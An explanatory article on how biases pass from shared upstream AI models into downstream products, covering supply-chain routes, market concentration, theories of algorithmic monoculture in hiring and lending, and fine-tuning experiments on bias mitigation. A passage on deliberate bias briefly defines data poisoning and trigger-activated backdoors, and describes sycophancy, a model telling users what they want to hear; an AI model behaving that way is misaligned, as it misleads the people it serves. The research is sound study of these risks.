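# How biases spread through AI systems that share an upstream model

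## What it means for many AI systems to depend on one model

Most companies that sell an AI product rent a large general-purpose model from one of a few developers, or download one, and add their own instructions, data and interface. This saves them the cost of training a powerful model from scratch. As a result, products with different names, makers and purposes can depend on the same model. If that model is biased against a group of people, a political view or a way of speaking, the bias may appear in all of them.

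An upstream model is one that other AI systems call, adapt or learn from, or that filters their inputs and outputs. A downstream system is a product or model that depends on it. Bias here means a systematic lean in a model's outputs for or against a group, a view or a way of speaking, whether or not that lean is unfair. Researchers call it bias transfer when a downstream system shows a bias that its upstream model had.

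### Five routes of dependence

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) represents these dependencies as a graph. Each model or dataset is a point, with an arrow to anything made with it. Two products share an upstream model if following the arrows backward from each leads to the same model. The arrows stand for quite different operations, though, and the obstacles to passing on a bias differ among them.

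The simplest form of dependence is a direct call to the model. For example, a customer types a question into a bank's support assistant. The bank's software adds some instructions, sends everything to a developer's model over the internet and displays the reply. Apart from those instructions and any checks the bank runs, little prevents the model's biases from reaching the customer. If the developer replaces the model with a new version, every application that isn't set to keep using an older one gets the change at once.

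Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset for a particular use. Hopkins and colleagues give the example of an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation makes the language model, and another fine-tunes it on data from two hospitals. A bias from the original training may survive fine-tuning. The hospital data may also weaken it or add a new one. Hopkins and colleagues compare the result to a blended soup rather than Lego bricks, because the effects of the two rounds of training mix and it is hard to tell afterwards which of these happened.

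A company can also depend on a model that it never runs in its product. In a process called distillation, the company collects answers from a large model, the teacher, and trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate them. Suggested replies on a phone could work this way, since the largest models don't fit on a phone. If the teacher writes warmer replies to some names than to others, the student's training examples contain that difference.

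Sharing training data differs from the other cases because the systems have a dataset in common and may not share a model. For example, two rival companies might each train a photo-sorting app on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) points out that models trained on ImageNet often pick up the same shortcuts, such as treating green grass as a sign of a cow. Both apps might then miss a cow on a beach, although neither company has used the other's model. The general idea, which researchers call the component-sharing hypothesis, is that systems with parts in common will tend to fail the same people.

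An upstream model can also serve as a filter or a judge, in which case users may never read any text it wrote. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of early ChatGPT, which paired a language model with a separate content filter. A photo-sharing service that screens uploads with a model has the same structure. Gipiškis and colleagues warn that such moderation tools may rate images of women as more sexually suggestive than similar images of men, so that the service hides more of what women post. A judge gives a score instead of a yes or no. It might rank job applicants or grade another model's answers during training, and the model being trained can then pick up the judge's preferences. A product can therefore be biased even if its developer carefully chose an even-handed model to write the text.

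Real products combine these routes. In a hiring tool that Hopkins and colleagues describe, text-recognition software feeds a text extractor, which feeds a model that predicts candidate quality, and the prediction feeds the tool the employer uses. The employer probably knows its direct supplier, and perhaps that supplier's supplier, but is mostly guessing about anything further back. Two tools bought to provide independent opinions may therefore share an upstream model without either vendor knowing. The buyer also can't always fix problems that originate upstream. Hopkins and colleagues call control "dispersed" when an upstream change has effects that no downstream adjustment can reverse.

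### How concentrated the dependence is

Three companies receive 95% of the money that enterprises spend on calling models through an API (the interface through which one program uses another), according to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a venture capital firm's annual report on business spending on AI. Anthropic receives 55%, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which is a reason for some caution about these figures. Spending also understates dependence on open-source models, which anyone can download and run. They account for only 4% of the spending in Menlo's figures but 19% of the usage.

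The same three companies appear in a different order on other measures. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports August data on the platforms that companies use to build agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. Of 162 enterprises that named a primary platform, 33% chose OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic, for a total of 68%. A platform is not quite the same as a model, but the gap between 68% and 95% suggests how much the result depends on what one counts.

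Finance has some of the better independent data on dependence on shared models. Garvey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, found that 63% of financial firms use internal workflows built on external models. OpenAI supplies 76% of firms, Google 57% and Anthropic 35%. These shares total 168%, so many firms have more than one supplier. The survey covered 628 institutions, vendors and regulators in 151 jurisdictions, according to Prabhudesai (2026), in *FinTech firms lead as AI becomes mainstream in finance*. About two-thirds of the firms do not monitor their AI for bias, so they could easily miss a bias from an upstream model.

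In the survey of firms reported in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the top three companies made up 44% of the model providers named. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), the 2026 edition of the survey found that third parties supply 39% of firms' AI systems and 53% of the systems that firms class as highly material. Two years earlier, those shares were 33% and 35%. The 2026 survey also gives a top-three share of 79%, but for cloud and computing providers rather than model providers.

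All of these figures count companies rather than models. A large developer sells several models at once and replaces them often, so two of its customers may be running different ones, and the figures therefore overstate dependence on any single model. They also understate it in some cases, because a firm that buys software from a vendor may not know whose model the vendor uses.

### Accidental and deliberate bias

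Bommasani and colleagues trace unintended bias in an upstream model to the data, to the choices of the people who build the model, and to who those people are. Training data may contain few examples of African American English, and the model then handles it badly. The people who label data bring their own judgements to it, as do those who decide which labels are available. Compressing a model so that it needs less computing power also appears to enlarge its biases. Bommasani and colleagues call the result intrinsic bias, a property of the upstream model that harms no one until somebody builds an application on it. They distinguish it from extrinsic harm, which people experience from a particular product. The distinction is useful because a test of the upstream model measures only the intrinsic bias.

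People can deliberately bias a model through instructions, training choices or tampering. Standing instructions, which the model receives before each conversation, can tell it to favour one side of a dispute. Training can instil a bias more deeply, for instance by rewarding slanted answers until the model gives them unprompted. Tampering is an unauthorised change to the model. An attacker may add misleading examples to the training data (data poisoning) or install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

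The output alone often does not reveal whether a bias is accidental or deliberate. Gipiškis and colleagues discuss sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they would like to hear. It can arise by accident, because the people who rate answers during training prefer agreement, or a developer can configure it on purpose to make the product more pleasant. A deliberate bias can also be benign, as when a developer trains a model to avoid ethnic slurs.

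Where a bias is introduced affects how far it spreads. Suppose a developer writes a slanted instruction for its own chatbot. Other companies that call the underlying model directly, or fine-tune a downloaded copy, do not receive that instruction. If the developer had trained the slant into the model instead, those companies would start with it. But a student model distilled from the chatbot's answers may also pick up the effect of the instruction, even if the company training it never sees the text.

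### Transfer, shared errors and growth

People worried about shared models often conflate three claims: that a bias passes from an upstream model into a product, that many products make errors about the same people, and that the bias grows over time. Any of these can be true while the others are false, and each needs different evidence.

To show that a bias passed from an upstream model to a downstream system, a researcher has to find it in both and rule out the downstream developer's own data as the source. The best check is to compare the system with a second one, made in the same way from an upstream model without the bias.

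Systems share an error when they fail the same person, and measurements of group averages can miss this entirely. Ten lenders might all inherit a slight bias against applicants from one district but reject different residents, because each lender weighs income and savings differently. Conversely, if a CV-reading model garbles two-column layouts, every employer that relies on it would lose the same applicants, even without bias against any social group.

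Amplification means that a bias becomes larger than it was at its source, through repetition, social influence or retraining. Showing that this has happened requires repeated measurements and a mechanism. Hopkins and colleagues describe one possible loop, in which a company publishes articles written with a language model and the developer then collects those articles as training data for the next version. Such a loop does not necessarily make the bias grow. If a model starts with a bias of 10 percentage points and each round of retraining passes on 80% of it, about 3 points remain after five rounds. If each round instead multiplies the bias by 1.2, it reaches about 25 points. The bias grows only if the multiplier is above one, which has to be determined empirically.

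Bommasani and colleagues add to the confusion by using "amplify" both for a model that exaggerates the bias in its training data and for a bias that reaches more areas of life because more applications use the model. A bias can spread to a hundred products without becoming stronger in any of them.

### Monoculture and the baseline of independence

The vocabulary for shared errors comes from farming. A monoculture is a field or region planted with a single crop, which is cheap to run but can be wiped out by one disease. Writers on computer security borrowed the idea for networks of machines that run the same software. In 1989 Clifford Stoll used it to explain why the Morris worm, a self-copying program that had spread through the early internet, did limited damage. The worm could infect only certain kinds of system, so it reached a couple of thousand of the roughly fifty thousand computers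 on the network. Uniform software also has advantages, because its many users find each fault sooner and one repair works for everyone.

In 2021 Kleinberg and Raghavan applied the term "algorithmic monoculture" to decisions about people, using a mathematical model of employers that rank applicants with the same algorithm. The term means that many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, and its opposite is polyculture. That year Bommasani and colleagues applied the idea to models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, which they named foundation models. They saw a long trend towards sameness, in which machine learning had spread common learning algorithms across applications, deep learning had spread common neural network designs, and now applications shared the model itself. Almost all of the best language systems of the time were adaptations of a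 few models such as BERT, which Google Search also used. An improvement to such a model benefits everything built on it, but a flaw in it is also a single point of failure.

In their abstract, Bommasani and colleagues state without qualification that adapted models inherit the defects of the foundation model. They are more cautious in their chapter on ethics, where they call for research into how far similar training data leads to uniform failures and allow that developers might remove an unwanted behaviour during each adaptation. The cautious version fits what anyone could know in 2021, when companies kept most information about deployed systems private. The stronger version has persisted nonetheless, and Gipiškis and colleagues list correlated failures among a model's derivatives as a standard risk.

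Outcome homogenization means that the same people get the same result from many systems more often than chance would produce. Its most serious form is systemic rejection, in which every system that assesses a person rejects them. (Some papers call this systemic exclusion.) Testing for such failures requires knowing how much agreement to expect if the systems had no model in common. For systemic rejection, this baseline of independence is the rate expected if each system decided independently at its own rejection rate, and it is calculated by multiplying those rates together.

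Suppose ten employers each reject 40% of applicants, and 10,000 people apply to all ten. If the employers decide independently, the share rejected everywhere is 0.4 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 9,500, which is roughly one person. If all ten use one identical model, they all reject the same 40%, and 4,000 people get no offer. Each employer still rejects 4,000 applicants, and the average applicant still gets four rejections, but the rejections now all go to the same people.

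Most real cases would fall in between. If five of the employers share a model and the other five decide on their own, there are in effect six separate decisions, and 0.4 to the sixth power gives about 41 people rejected by all ten. That is far fewer than the 4,000 rejected when all ten share a model, but 39 times the baseline in which all ten decide independently.

The baseline's weakness is that it treats all applicants as alike. Suppose half of the 10,000 are weak candidates whom each employer rejects 70% of the time, and half are strong candidates whom each rejects 10% of the time. The overall rejection rate is still 40%. But even if the employers share nothing and decide independently, about 141 people are now rejected by every employer, well over a hundred times the baseline. Employers who read the same CVs will agree to some extent because the CVs differ in quality. A rate of systemic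 rejection above the baseline is therefore evidence that decisions are correlated, but showing that a common model is the reason takes further work.

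## Theories of many decision-makers using one algorithm

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that when competing employers all switch to the same hiring algorithm, they can all end up with worse hires, even if the algorithm is more accurate than their previous methods and works as intended.

### Two firms and one ranking

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. The candidates differ in value, and both firms would agree on who is best if they could see it, but each has only an imperfect ranking. A firm can get its ranking from its own recruiter or from an algorithm sold by a single vendor. The two recruiters are equally accurate and make independent errors. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter, but if both firms buy it, they receive the same list. The firms hire in a random order. The first hires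 the top candidate on its list, and the second hires the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm always gets the algorithm's second choice. If it used its own recruiter instead, it would often get the recruiter's first choice, because the recruiter may well disagree with the algorithm about who is best. That person can be a better hire than the algorithm's second choice, even if the recruiter ranks candidates slightly less accurately. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee that has hired its favourite candidate and has one more post to fill. The committee can take the runner-up, or it can meet again the next day and rank the remaining candidates afresh. Under some fairly common assumptions, meeting again is worthwhile.

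A small example shows how this can trap both firms. Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0, and rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a constant factor. Let that factor be 0.5 for the recruiters and 0.46 for the algorithm. A recruiter then puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The average value of a firm's hire depends on both firms' choices:

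| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then averages 1.236, but would have averaged 1.241 if both had kept their recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can make every driver's journey longer.

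The loss in this example is only half a percent, and it occurs in a narrow range, when the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better to keep its recruiter, and above it both firms gain by sharing the algorithm.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a harmful range exists, however good the recruiters are, whenever two conditions hold. The first is a preference for independence, which requires that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, each list's first choice is better, on average, than its second. In symbols, E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0, where π₁ and π₂ are the values of the top two candidates on one list and σ₁ is the value of the top candidate on the other. The second is a preference for weaker competition, meaning that the firm hiring second does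 better if the firm hiring first used a less accurate list and so left better candidates behind.

The proof starts with a firm whose rival uses the algorithm. If the algorithm is only as accurate as a recruiter, the firm prefers its own recruiter, because of the preference for independence. If the algorithm is nearly perfect, the firm prefers the algorithm. At some level of accuracy in between, the firm does equally well with either. But it would do better if both firms used recruiters, because a rival using a recruiter is weaker competition. Making the algorithm very slightly more accurate than this level therefore leads both firms to adopt it, while leaving them worse off than if both had used recruiters.

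Rankings that follow the Mallows model always meet both conditions. Rankings of three candidates also meet them if each candidate's score contains random error from a normal or Laplace distribution. The conditions can fail with more candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan give a case with 15 candidates and Laplace errors in which the second firm does better by copying its rival's list than by using an equally accurate list of its own. In the Plackett–Luce model, another standard model of rankings, copying makes no difference, and every firm should use the most accurate ranking it can find.

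The theorem therefore shows that sharing a better algorithm can do harm, not that it usually does. The harms in the paper's numerical examples are also small. With three candidates and normal errors, total value can be about 4% lower with the shared algorithm than with recruiters. With three firms and four candidates, one calculation gives each firm 0.551 instead of 0.552. When Kleinberg and Raghavan allow for employees who cost more than they produce, the harm can be much larger, and a shared algorithm can turn an overall gain into a loss.

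### Large markets

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a large labour market with more applicants than places. Each firm gives every applicant a score, which is the applicant's true value plus a random error. Firms make offers to everyone who scores above their minimum, and applicants accept the offer they like best. An applicant's error is the same at every firm under monoculture and differs between firms under polyculture.

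Under polyculture, an applicant needs only one firm to score them above the bar, so only their highest score matters. With many firms, nearly every applicant gets a lucky score somewhere, so luck no longer separates them, and the bar rises until only the best applicants clear it. As the number of firms grows, the market comes close to hiring the people it would hire with perfect information, even though the firms tell each other nothing. Under monoculture, all firms make the same error about an applicant, so adding firms doesn't help. Many firms using poor but independent scores can therefore choose better applicants than firms that all rely on one good score.

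This result holds only if very large errors are rare (technically, if the error distribution has a lighter tail than an exponential distribution). Otherwise, a weak applicant can beat a strong one by getting a single score that is far too high. Peng and Garg later proved that a large polyculture does no better than a lottery when the tails are heavy enough, as Hedden and Raghavan note in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026).

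Peng and Garg also find benefits in monoculture. The same number of people get jobs in either case, since the number of places is the same, but under monoculture anyone who qualifies at one firm qualifies at all of them and can take their first choice. Under polyculture, successful applicants more often have to settle for a firm they like less. For some strong applicants, monoculture raises both the chance of getting their favourite job and the chance of getting no job.

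Monoculture also benefits people who can't afford to apply widely. Under polyculture, each extra application is another chance at a lucky score, whereas under monoculture it brings the same score. Peng and Garg cite figures from American college admissions showing that applicants who sent 15 or more applications through a shared online system were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school. Unequal numbers of applications also make polyculture worse at selection, because persistent applicants displace better ones who applied to fewer places.

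These proofs assume that applicants' preferences are random and unrelated. Peng and Garg relaxed this assumption in simulations with 1,000 applicants and ten firms of 50 places each. Applicants tended to want the same firms, and all three results kept the same direction. Peng and Garg do not claim to address bias against groups. In their model, polyculture works because errors about a person differ from firm to firm. If every firm's model undervalued the same group, perhaps because all the models came from one upstream model, adding more firms would not average out that error.

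### The moral case against monoculture

The harm discussed so far is to the quality of hiring. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) focus on the people an algorithm rejects. They concede that an arbitrary decision, meaning one that doesn't serve the decision-maker's own aims, usually doesn't wrong the person rejected. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but in their view wrongs nobody, because an employer doesn't owe it to applicants to pursue its own interests well. They make exceptions for decision-makers who break a promise about how they will choose, reject people for their race or sex, or work in special settings such as criminal justice.

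The position changes when one tool with such a quirk serves most of a sector. Someone rejected by one employer can normally try another, but here most of the others use the same tool. Exclusion from most jobs or most loans is a serious harm on many moral theories, including those that focus on people's capabilities, their autonomy, the fate of the worst off or equal standing in society. Such a harm needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. A rule that does help employers has some justification, but Creel and Hellman doubt that this is always enough when the exclusion is nearly complete. How bad the exclusion is depends on how much of the sector uses the tool and how much people need what they are refused. Creel and Hellman say that they assume rather than prove that such exclusion is wrong, since a full defence would take a book.

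They describe how such a quirk could get into a model. Suppose the training data contains a handful of graduates of Williams College, a small American college, who all happened to be bad employees. The model may learn to reject Williams graduates. A rival vendor's model may learn the same thing from the same data, so breaking up a monopoly might not solve the problem. Equal acceptance rates for men and women, or for black and white applicants, would not solve it either, since a tool could still reject the same few individuals everywhere.

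An employer would often lose nothing by using a different model. Creel and Hellman imagine 1,000 applicants of whom ten are well qualified. One model misses only Juan, and another misses only Alice. The two are equally accurate, so accuracy is no reason for every firm to adopt the one that rejects Juan. Creel and Hellman propose that firms choose among equally accurate models at random, and Jain, Creel and Wilson defend randomising more generally in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning* (2024).

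Creel has since developed a different argument, in an unpublished manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan summarise. It rests on contractualism, a theory associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, which holds that an arrangement is wrong if people living under it could reasonably reject it. Creel argues that people whom every employer screens out could reasonably reject monoculture, provided that a cheap and workable alternative would reduce such exclusion rather than just shift it to others. Her preferred alternative is for individual firms to add some randomness to their screening. In her terms, the excluded people lack a chance, which she defines as "an algorithmic score that guarantees that the candidate will receive human consideration".

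The argument doesn't require the excluded people to belong to any particular group. In a talk announced in MIT LIDS's *AI4Society Seminar* (2025), Creel asked whether repeated exclusion by an algorithm's quirks is unfair only if it correlates with bias. She argues in her manuscript that discrimination does not account for all the harm.

### The reply from a fixed number of jobs

Hedden and Raghavan (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 model) think that most of this case fails. They start with Creel's definition of a chance. They argue that an applicant whom the software screens out had a chance before applying, just as a sports team that misses the playoffs had a chance of winning the championship when the season began. They accept that human consideration can bring encouragement or interview practice, but they see little value in it if it doesn't lead to a job and the applicant perhaps never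 learns of it. They therefore set screening aside and ask who ends up employed in a simplified market where algorithms rank everyone and firms hire directly from the rankings.

This step is bigger than it may appear, because Creel's claim is about how many people get past the software, and that number isn't fixed. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) study the same question with hiring-vendor data in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. Someone who thinks that being heard by a person matters in itself can accept everything that follows and still agree with Creel.

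Hedden and Raghavan's main point is that when 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without, however many algorithms the firms use. Rejection by one firm in a monoculture also does not mean rejection by all, because once the first firm has hired its top-ranked candidate, the second-ranked candidate is at the top of the next firm's list.

They illustrate this with three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that hire one person each, with Firm 1 going first. If the firms share an algorithm, there are six possible rankings. C goes jobless only by coming last, which happens in two of the six (A, B, C and B, A, C). If each firm has its own algorithm, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings. C now goes jobless in two ways:

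- Firm 1 puts A first, which happens in two of its six rankings, and Firm 2 puts B above C, which happens in three of its six. That makes six pairs.
- Firm 1 puts B first and Firm 2 puts A above C, which makes another six pairs.

The total is 12 of 36. If all rankings are equally likely, C's risk is therefore one in three under either system.

The equal odds depend on treating the rankings as random, so that they contain no information about the candidates. If the algorithms are informative, one person still goes jobless, but it may be a different person under each system. Peng and Garg's result suggests that in a large market, monoculture will more often leave out someone who deserved a job, and Hedden and Raghavan accept that the two systems will probably exclude different people.

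That leaves open whether monoculture is more likely to shut out an entire social group. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, a shared algorithm does this only if it ranks all the group's members in the bottom ten. Hedden and Raghavan point out that polyculture can shut out a group without all 90 algorithms ranking its members that low. A person can come second on every list and still go jobless if each firm's first choice is somebody different. So even though all 90 algorithms are far less likely to rank a group in the bottom ten than one is, this doesn't show that polyculture is less likely to shut the group out.

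Another version of the objection is that polyculture may give most people some chance of a job, while monoculture gives each person a chance of either zero or one. But polyculture also fixes the outcome in advance if the algorithms involve no randomness and the order of hiring is settled. And even if fairness requires chances in proportion to merit, intermediate chances aren't always fairer. If two candidates ought to have chances of 90% and 10%, giving the job to the stronger one for certain is closer to those chances than tossing a coin.

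The objection might instead be that the same people lose out year after year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm will respond to new qualifications and experience, and that polyculture can also keep shutting out the same people. Suppose Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A. A and C get the jobs. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, A and C get the jobs again, and B is still unemployed. Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture might produce less turnover in practice, but find no general reason to expect it.

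They also reject two objections about agency. The first is that monoculture leaves people unable to improve their prospects, but a single algorithm can still reward education and effort. The second is that monoculture makes the system too easy to game, but under polyculture a candidate may do well by gaming one firm's test and ignoring the rest.

### Cases the reply does not cover

The reply depends on jobs being scarce and exclusive, so that one person's success uses up a place. Suppose instead that the same three candidates, A, B and C, are seeking approval from two lenders, each lender approves the top two on its list, and a person can hold approvals from both. If the lenders share an algorithm, both turn C down in two of the six rankings, or one in three. If they use independent algorithms, both turn C down in four of the 36 pairs of rankings, or one in nine, so sharing triples C's risk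 of systemic rejection in this case.

The earlier example of ten employers had the same structure. Each employer made offers to 6,000 of the 10,000 applicants, far more offers in total than the applicants could accept. Hedden and Raghavan agree that if firms hire everyone above a fixed threshold, more people find work under polyculture. They respond that using a fixed threshold amounts to assuming more jobs under polyculture, and that nobody has evidence that polyculture would substantially reduce unemployment.

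That is a good answer for jobs, but it doesn't apply everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan give the example of film awards, where every jury could choose the same actor, so strict monoculture would exclude more people. They expect competition to soften this effect, because few people would watch a second ceremony with the same winners. They extend the fixed-places argument to college admissions and, as a first approximation, to lending. The argument is less convincing for lending, since a lender that finds more good borrowers can often raise more money to lend. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

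Content filters, fraud checks and identity checks seem even less like hiring. Approving one person's post doesn't use up a place that someone else could have had. If many services rely on the same filter, anyone it wrongly blocks is blocked on all of them, and no one else necessarily gains. In such cases, independence is the right baseline.

The other assumption to test is ignorance about bias. Hedden and Raghavan observe that if nobody knows anything about the algorithms, every group faces the same risk under either system. If every available algorithm is so biased that it puts all the members of some group at the bottom, monoculture is certain to exclude a group, while polyculture may not. If no algorithm has such a bias, monoculture will not exclude a whole group, but polyculture might by accident. They don't consider any of these cases obviously more realistic than the others.

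The comparison is more definite when there is a known bias against one candidate. In the earlier example of two firms with one job each, suppose that one of two available algorithms always ranks C last, while the other is equally likely to produce any ranking. If both firms use the biased algorithm, C never gets a job. If both use the other, C goes jobless a third of the time. If these two outcomes are equally likely, C's overall risk of getting no job is 67%. If instead each firm uses a different algorithm and they hire in random order, the risk is 58%. Polyculture helps C somewhat, and C's prospects no longer depend entirely on which algorithm both firms choose. But if both algorithms rank C last, C goes jobless every time under either system. Using different algorithms protects people from a bias only if some of them don't have it, which is doubtful if they come from the same upstream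 model. Hedden and Raghavan add, in favour of monoculture, that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when a single algorithm produces it.

### Lost information and too little exploration

Hedden and Raghavan take the objections about information more seriously. They grant that independent judges can together draw on more information than a single shared algorithm, as both hiring models imply, but think the models overstate this advantage by assuming that the judges' errors are fully independent. Human recruiters make many of the same mistakes as one another, such as overrating attractive people and underrating those with foreign accents. Algorithms trained on similar data will also share mistakes.

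They also point out that a monoculture could use all the information in a polyculture if its single algorithm were an ensemble that combined the scores of many algorithms. In their simulated markets of 1,000 candidates, an ensemble that averaged all the firms' estimates produced the best hires, with polyculture close behind and an ordinary shared algorithm further back. The ensemble uses all the firms' information in every hiring decision, while each decision under polyculture uses only part of it.

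Hedden and Raghavan think perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture is that it explores too little. They model this with a bandit problem, in which people choose among slot machines with unknown payouts and learn only about the machines they play. If the best machine has an unlucky start, people who always play whatever looks best will abandon it. People who all see the same record will abandon it together, but if separate groups keep their own records, one group will probably keep playing and discover how good the machine is. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, monoculture is more likely to fail to identify the best option.

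Hiring forces some exploration, because firms can't all employ the same person. Even so, in simulations with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, firms made better hires under polyculture than under ordinary monoculture and learned more about who was good. Firms using an ensemble that pooled their initial information made much better hires than under either, and learned about as much as under polyculture. The danger may be smaller in practice, because real platforms also experiment deliberately and some exploration happens anyway when users' tastes vary.

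Hedden and Raghavan concede that the ensemble may be infeasible to build. Combining the judgement of every recruiter means asking every recruiter, which defeats much of the purpose of having an algorithm. Even if someone built it, averaging many models wouldn't remove a bias that they all have. An ensemble also still produces a single list, so where places aren't limited it can reject the same person everywhere, just as any other shared algorithm can.

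### A limit on the lost value

Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan left open how large the loss from a shared algorithm could be. Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) answer this in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* for a more general version of the model, with any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private rankings. In an equilibrium, no firm could do better by switching rankings on its own. The price of anarchy is the total value of the hires under the best possible choice of rankings, divided by their total value in the worst equilibrium. They prove that it is at most 2, so in any equilibrium, firms that choose their own rankings get at least half of the best attainable value.

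The proof compares the people hired in an equilibrium with those hired under the best arrangement. Suppose at least half of the best arrangement's value comes from people whom, in the equilibrium, other firms have already hired before a given firm's turn. The equilibrium includes those people, so it has at least half of the best arrangement's value. Otherwise, more than half of that value comes from people who are still available, and firms could expect to get at least that much value by switching to the rankings they would use under the best arrangement. Since no firm gains by switching, the equilibrium must already be worth at least that much.

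The bound requires that no hire have negative value, which rules out the cases where Kleinberg and Raghavan found that a gain turned into a loss. It also requires what Kleinberg and colleagues call stochastic consistency. Roughly, for any two candidates, a ranking must be at least as likely to put them in the right order as in the wrong one, wherever the other candidates are ranked. A ranking biased against a group can violate this condition. If the right order is only guaranteed to be at least (1 − δ) times as likely as the wrong one, the bound becomes 1 + 1/(1 − δ)², which is about 2.6 when δ is 0.2 and 5 when δ is 0.5. With no restriction on the rankings, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

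Kleinberg and colleagues call their result reassuring, and it does rule out a collapse in hiring quality under these conditions. But a loss of half would still be very large, and they construct markets that come arbitrarily close to it. The numerical examples in the 2021 paper suggest that ordinary losses may be far smaller. Firms that share a ranking may also be able to limit the damage. Baek, Bastani and Chen find in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) that total welfare can improve drastically if firms use the shared ranking strategically instead of simply following it.

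The bound covers only the total value of the people hired, not how the losses are distributed among candidates or groups. It also assumes that firms respond sensibly to the rankings their rivals use, which they can't do if they don't know they share an upstream model.

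## Experiments on adapting a biased model to new tasks

The theories of monoculture assume that firms sharing an algorithm also share its errors. That may not hold if each firm first adapts an upstream model to its own purpose, because further training can weaken a bias or replace it with a different one. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) use the name "bias transfer hypothesis" for the claim that stereotypes a language model learns in pretraining carry over into the tasks people later fine-tune it for. They also discuss the claim that the upstream model determines most of the downstream harm. A bias could easily survive fine-tuning and still account for only a small part of that harm, so evidence for one claim isn't necessarily evidence for the other.

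### How the experiments work

In the standard design, researchers fine-tune two versions of an upstream model, one more biased than the other, with the same data and settings and compare the results. Suppose a hate-speech filter wrongly flags harmless posts about Muslims more often than other harmless posts, by 12 percentage points if it starts from the more biased model and by 7 if it starts from the other. The upstream difference accounts for 5 points. Much of the remaining 7 may come from the fine-tuning data, in which case reducing the upstream model's bias further would not remove that part.

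Making two versions of a large model is expensive, so some researchers collect existing models instead and check whether the more biased ones lead to more biased products. This comparison is weaker because the models also differ in other ways. Another cheap option is to compare one model's biases before and after adaptation, for example by checking whether it still stereotypes the same occupations most. This shows whether the pattern persists, but not how large the bias is. If adaptation cut every stereotype to a tenth of its former strength, the correlation between before and after would still be perfect.

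### Removing a bias upstream

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested whether reducing a bias in an upstream model also reduces it in models fine-tuned from that model. They started with RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook released in 2019, and trained it to detect hate speech. Such detectors often flag harmless sentences such as "I am a Muslim", because they learn to associate the names of groups with hate. To prevent this, they penalised the model during training for relying on those names. They then discarded the final layer, which classifies the posts, and fine-tuned the rest on new posts from the same source without any further measures against bias.

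The test used 77,000 sentences built from templates. Each detector's score added up how far the false-alarm rate for each group was from the overall rate. A detector fine-tuned directly from RoBERTa scored 21.5. One that went through both rounds of training without the penalty scored 17.7, and one that had the penalty in the first round scored 10.0. The last two are the best comparison because they saw the same data. Applying the penalty during the final fine-tuning instead lowered the score further, to 4.8.

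The benefit was smaller when the second round used different data. For a detector trained first on posts from the social network Gab and then on posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, the upstream penalty reduced the score from 8.3 to 6.9. With the order reversed, the score fell from 14.0 to 12.2. Both differences are smaller than the variation between training runs.

Results were worse for one change of task. Jin and colleagues treated gender bias in a model that guesses people's occupations, then fine-tuned it to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The resulting model had a 9.3-point gap in performance between sentences that fit gender stereotypes and sentences that defy them. The gap was 10.5 points without the upstream treatment, but only 8.0 for a model that skipped the occupation task. The treatment therefore removed only part of the bias that the occupation training had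 added.

Steed and colleagues also used RoBERTa but altered the model itself before fine-tuning. In some versions they used a standard algorithm to remove gender from its representations of words. In others they added random noise to these representations, or skipped pretraining and started from random weights. They then fine-tuned the models to guess occupations from about 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed, or to detect toxic comments in a set of 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

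The upstream changes made little difference to the occupation task. The fine-tuned model was 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she", and removing gender from the word representations barely changed this. Even at fifty times its normal strength, the algorithm for removing gender left a pattern of bias across occupations that had a correlation of 0.96 with the pattern in the untreated model. For models without any pretraining, the correlation was 0.93. Those models had learned nothing beforehand, so they must have acquired the bias from the biographies.

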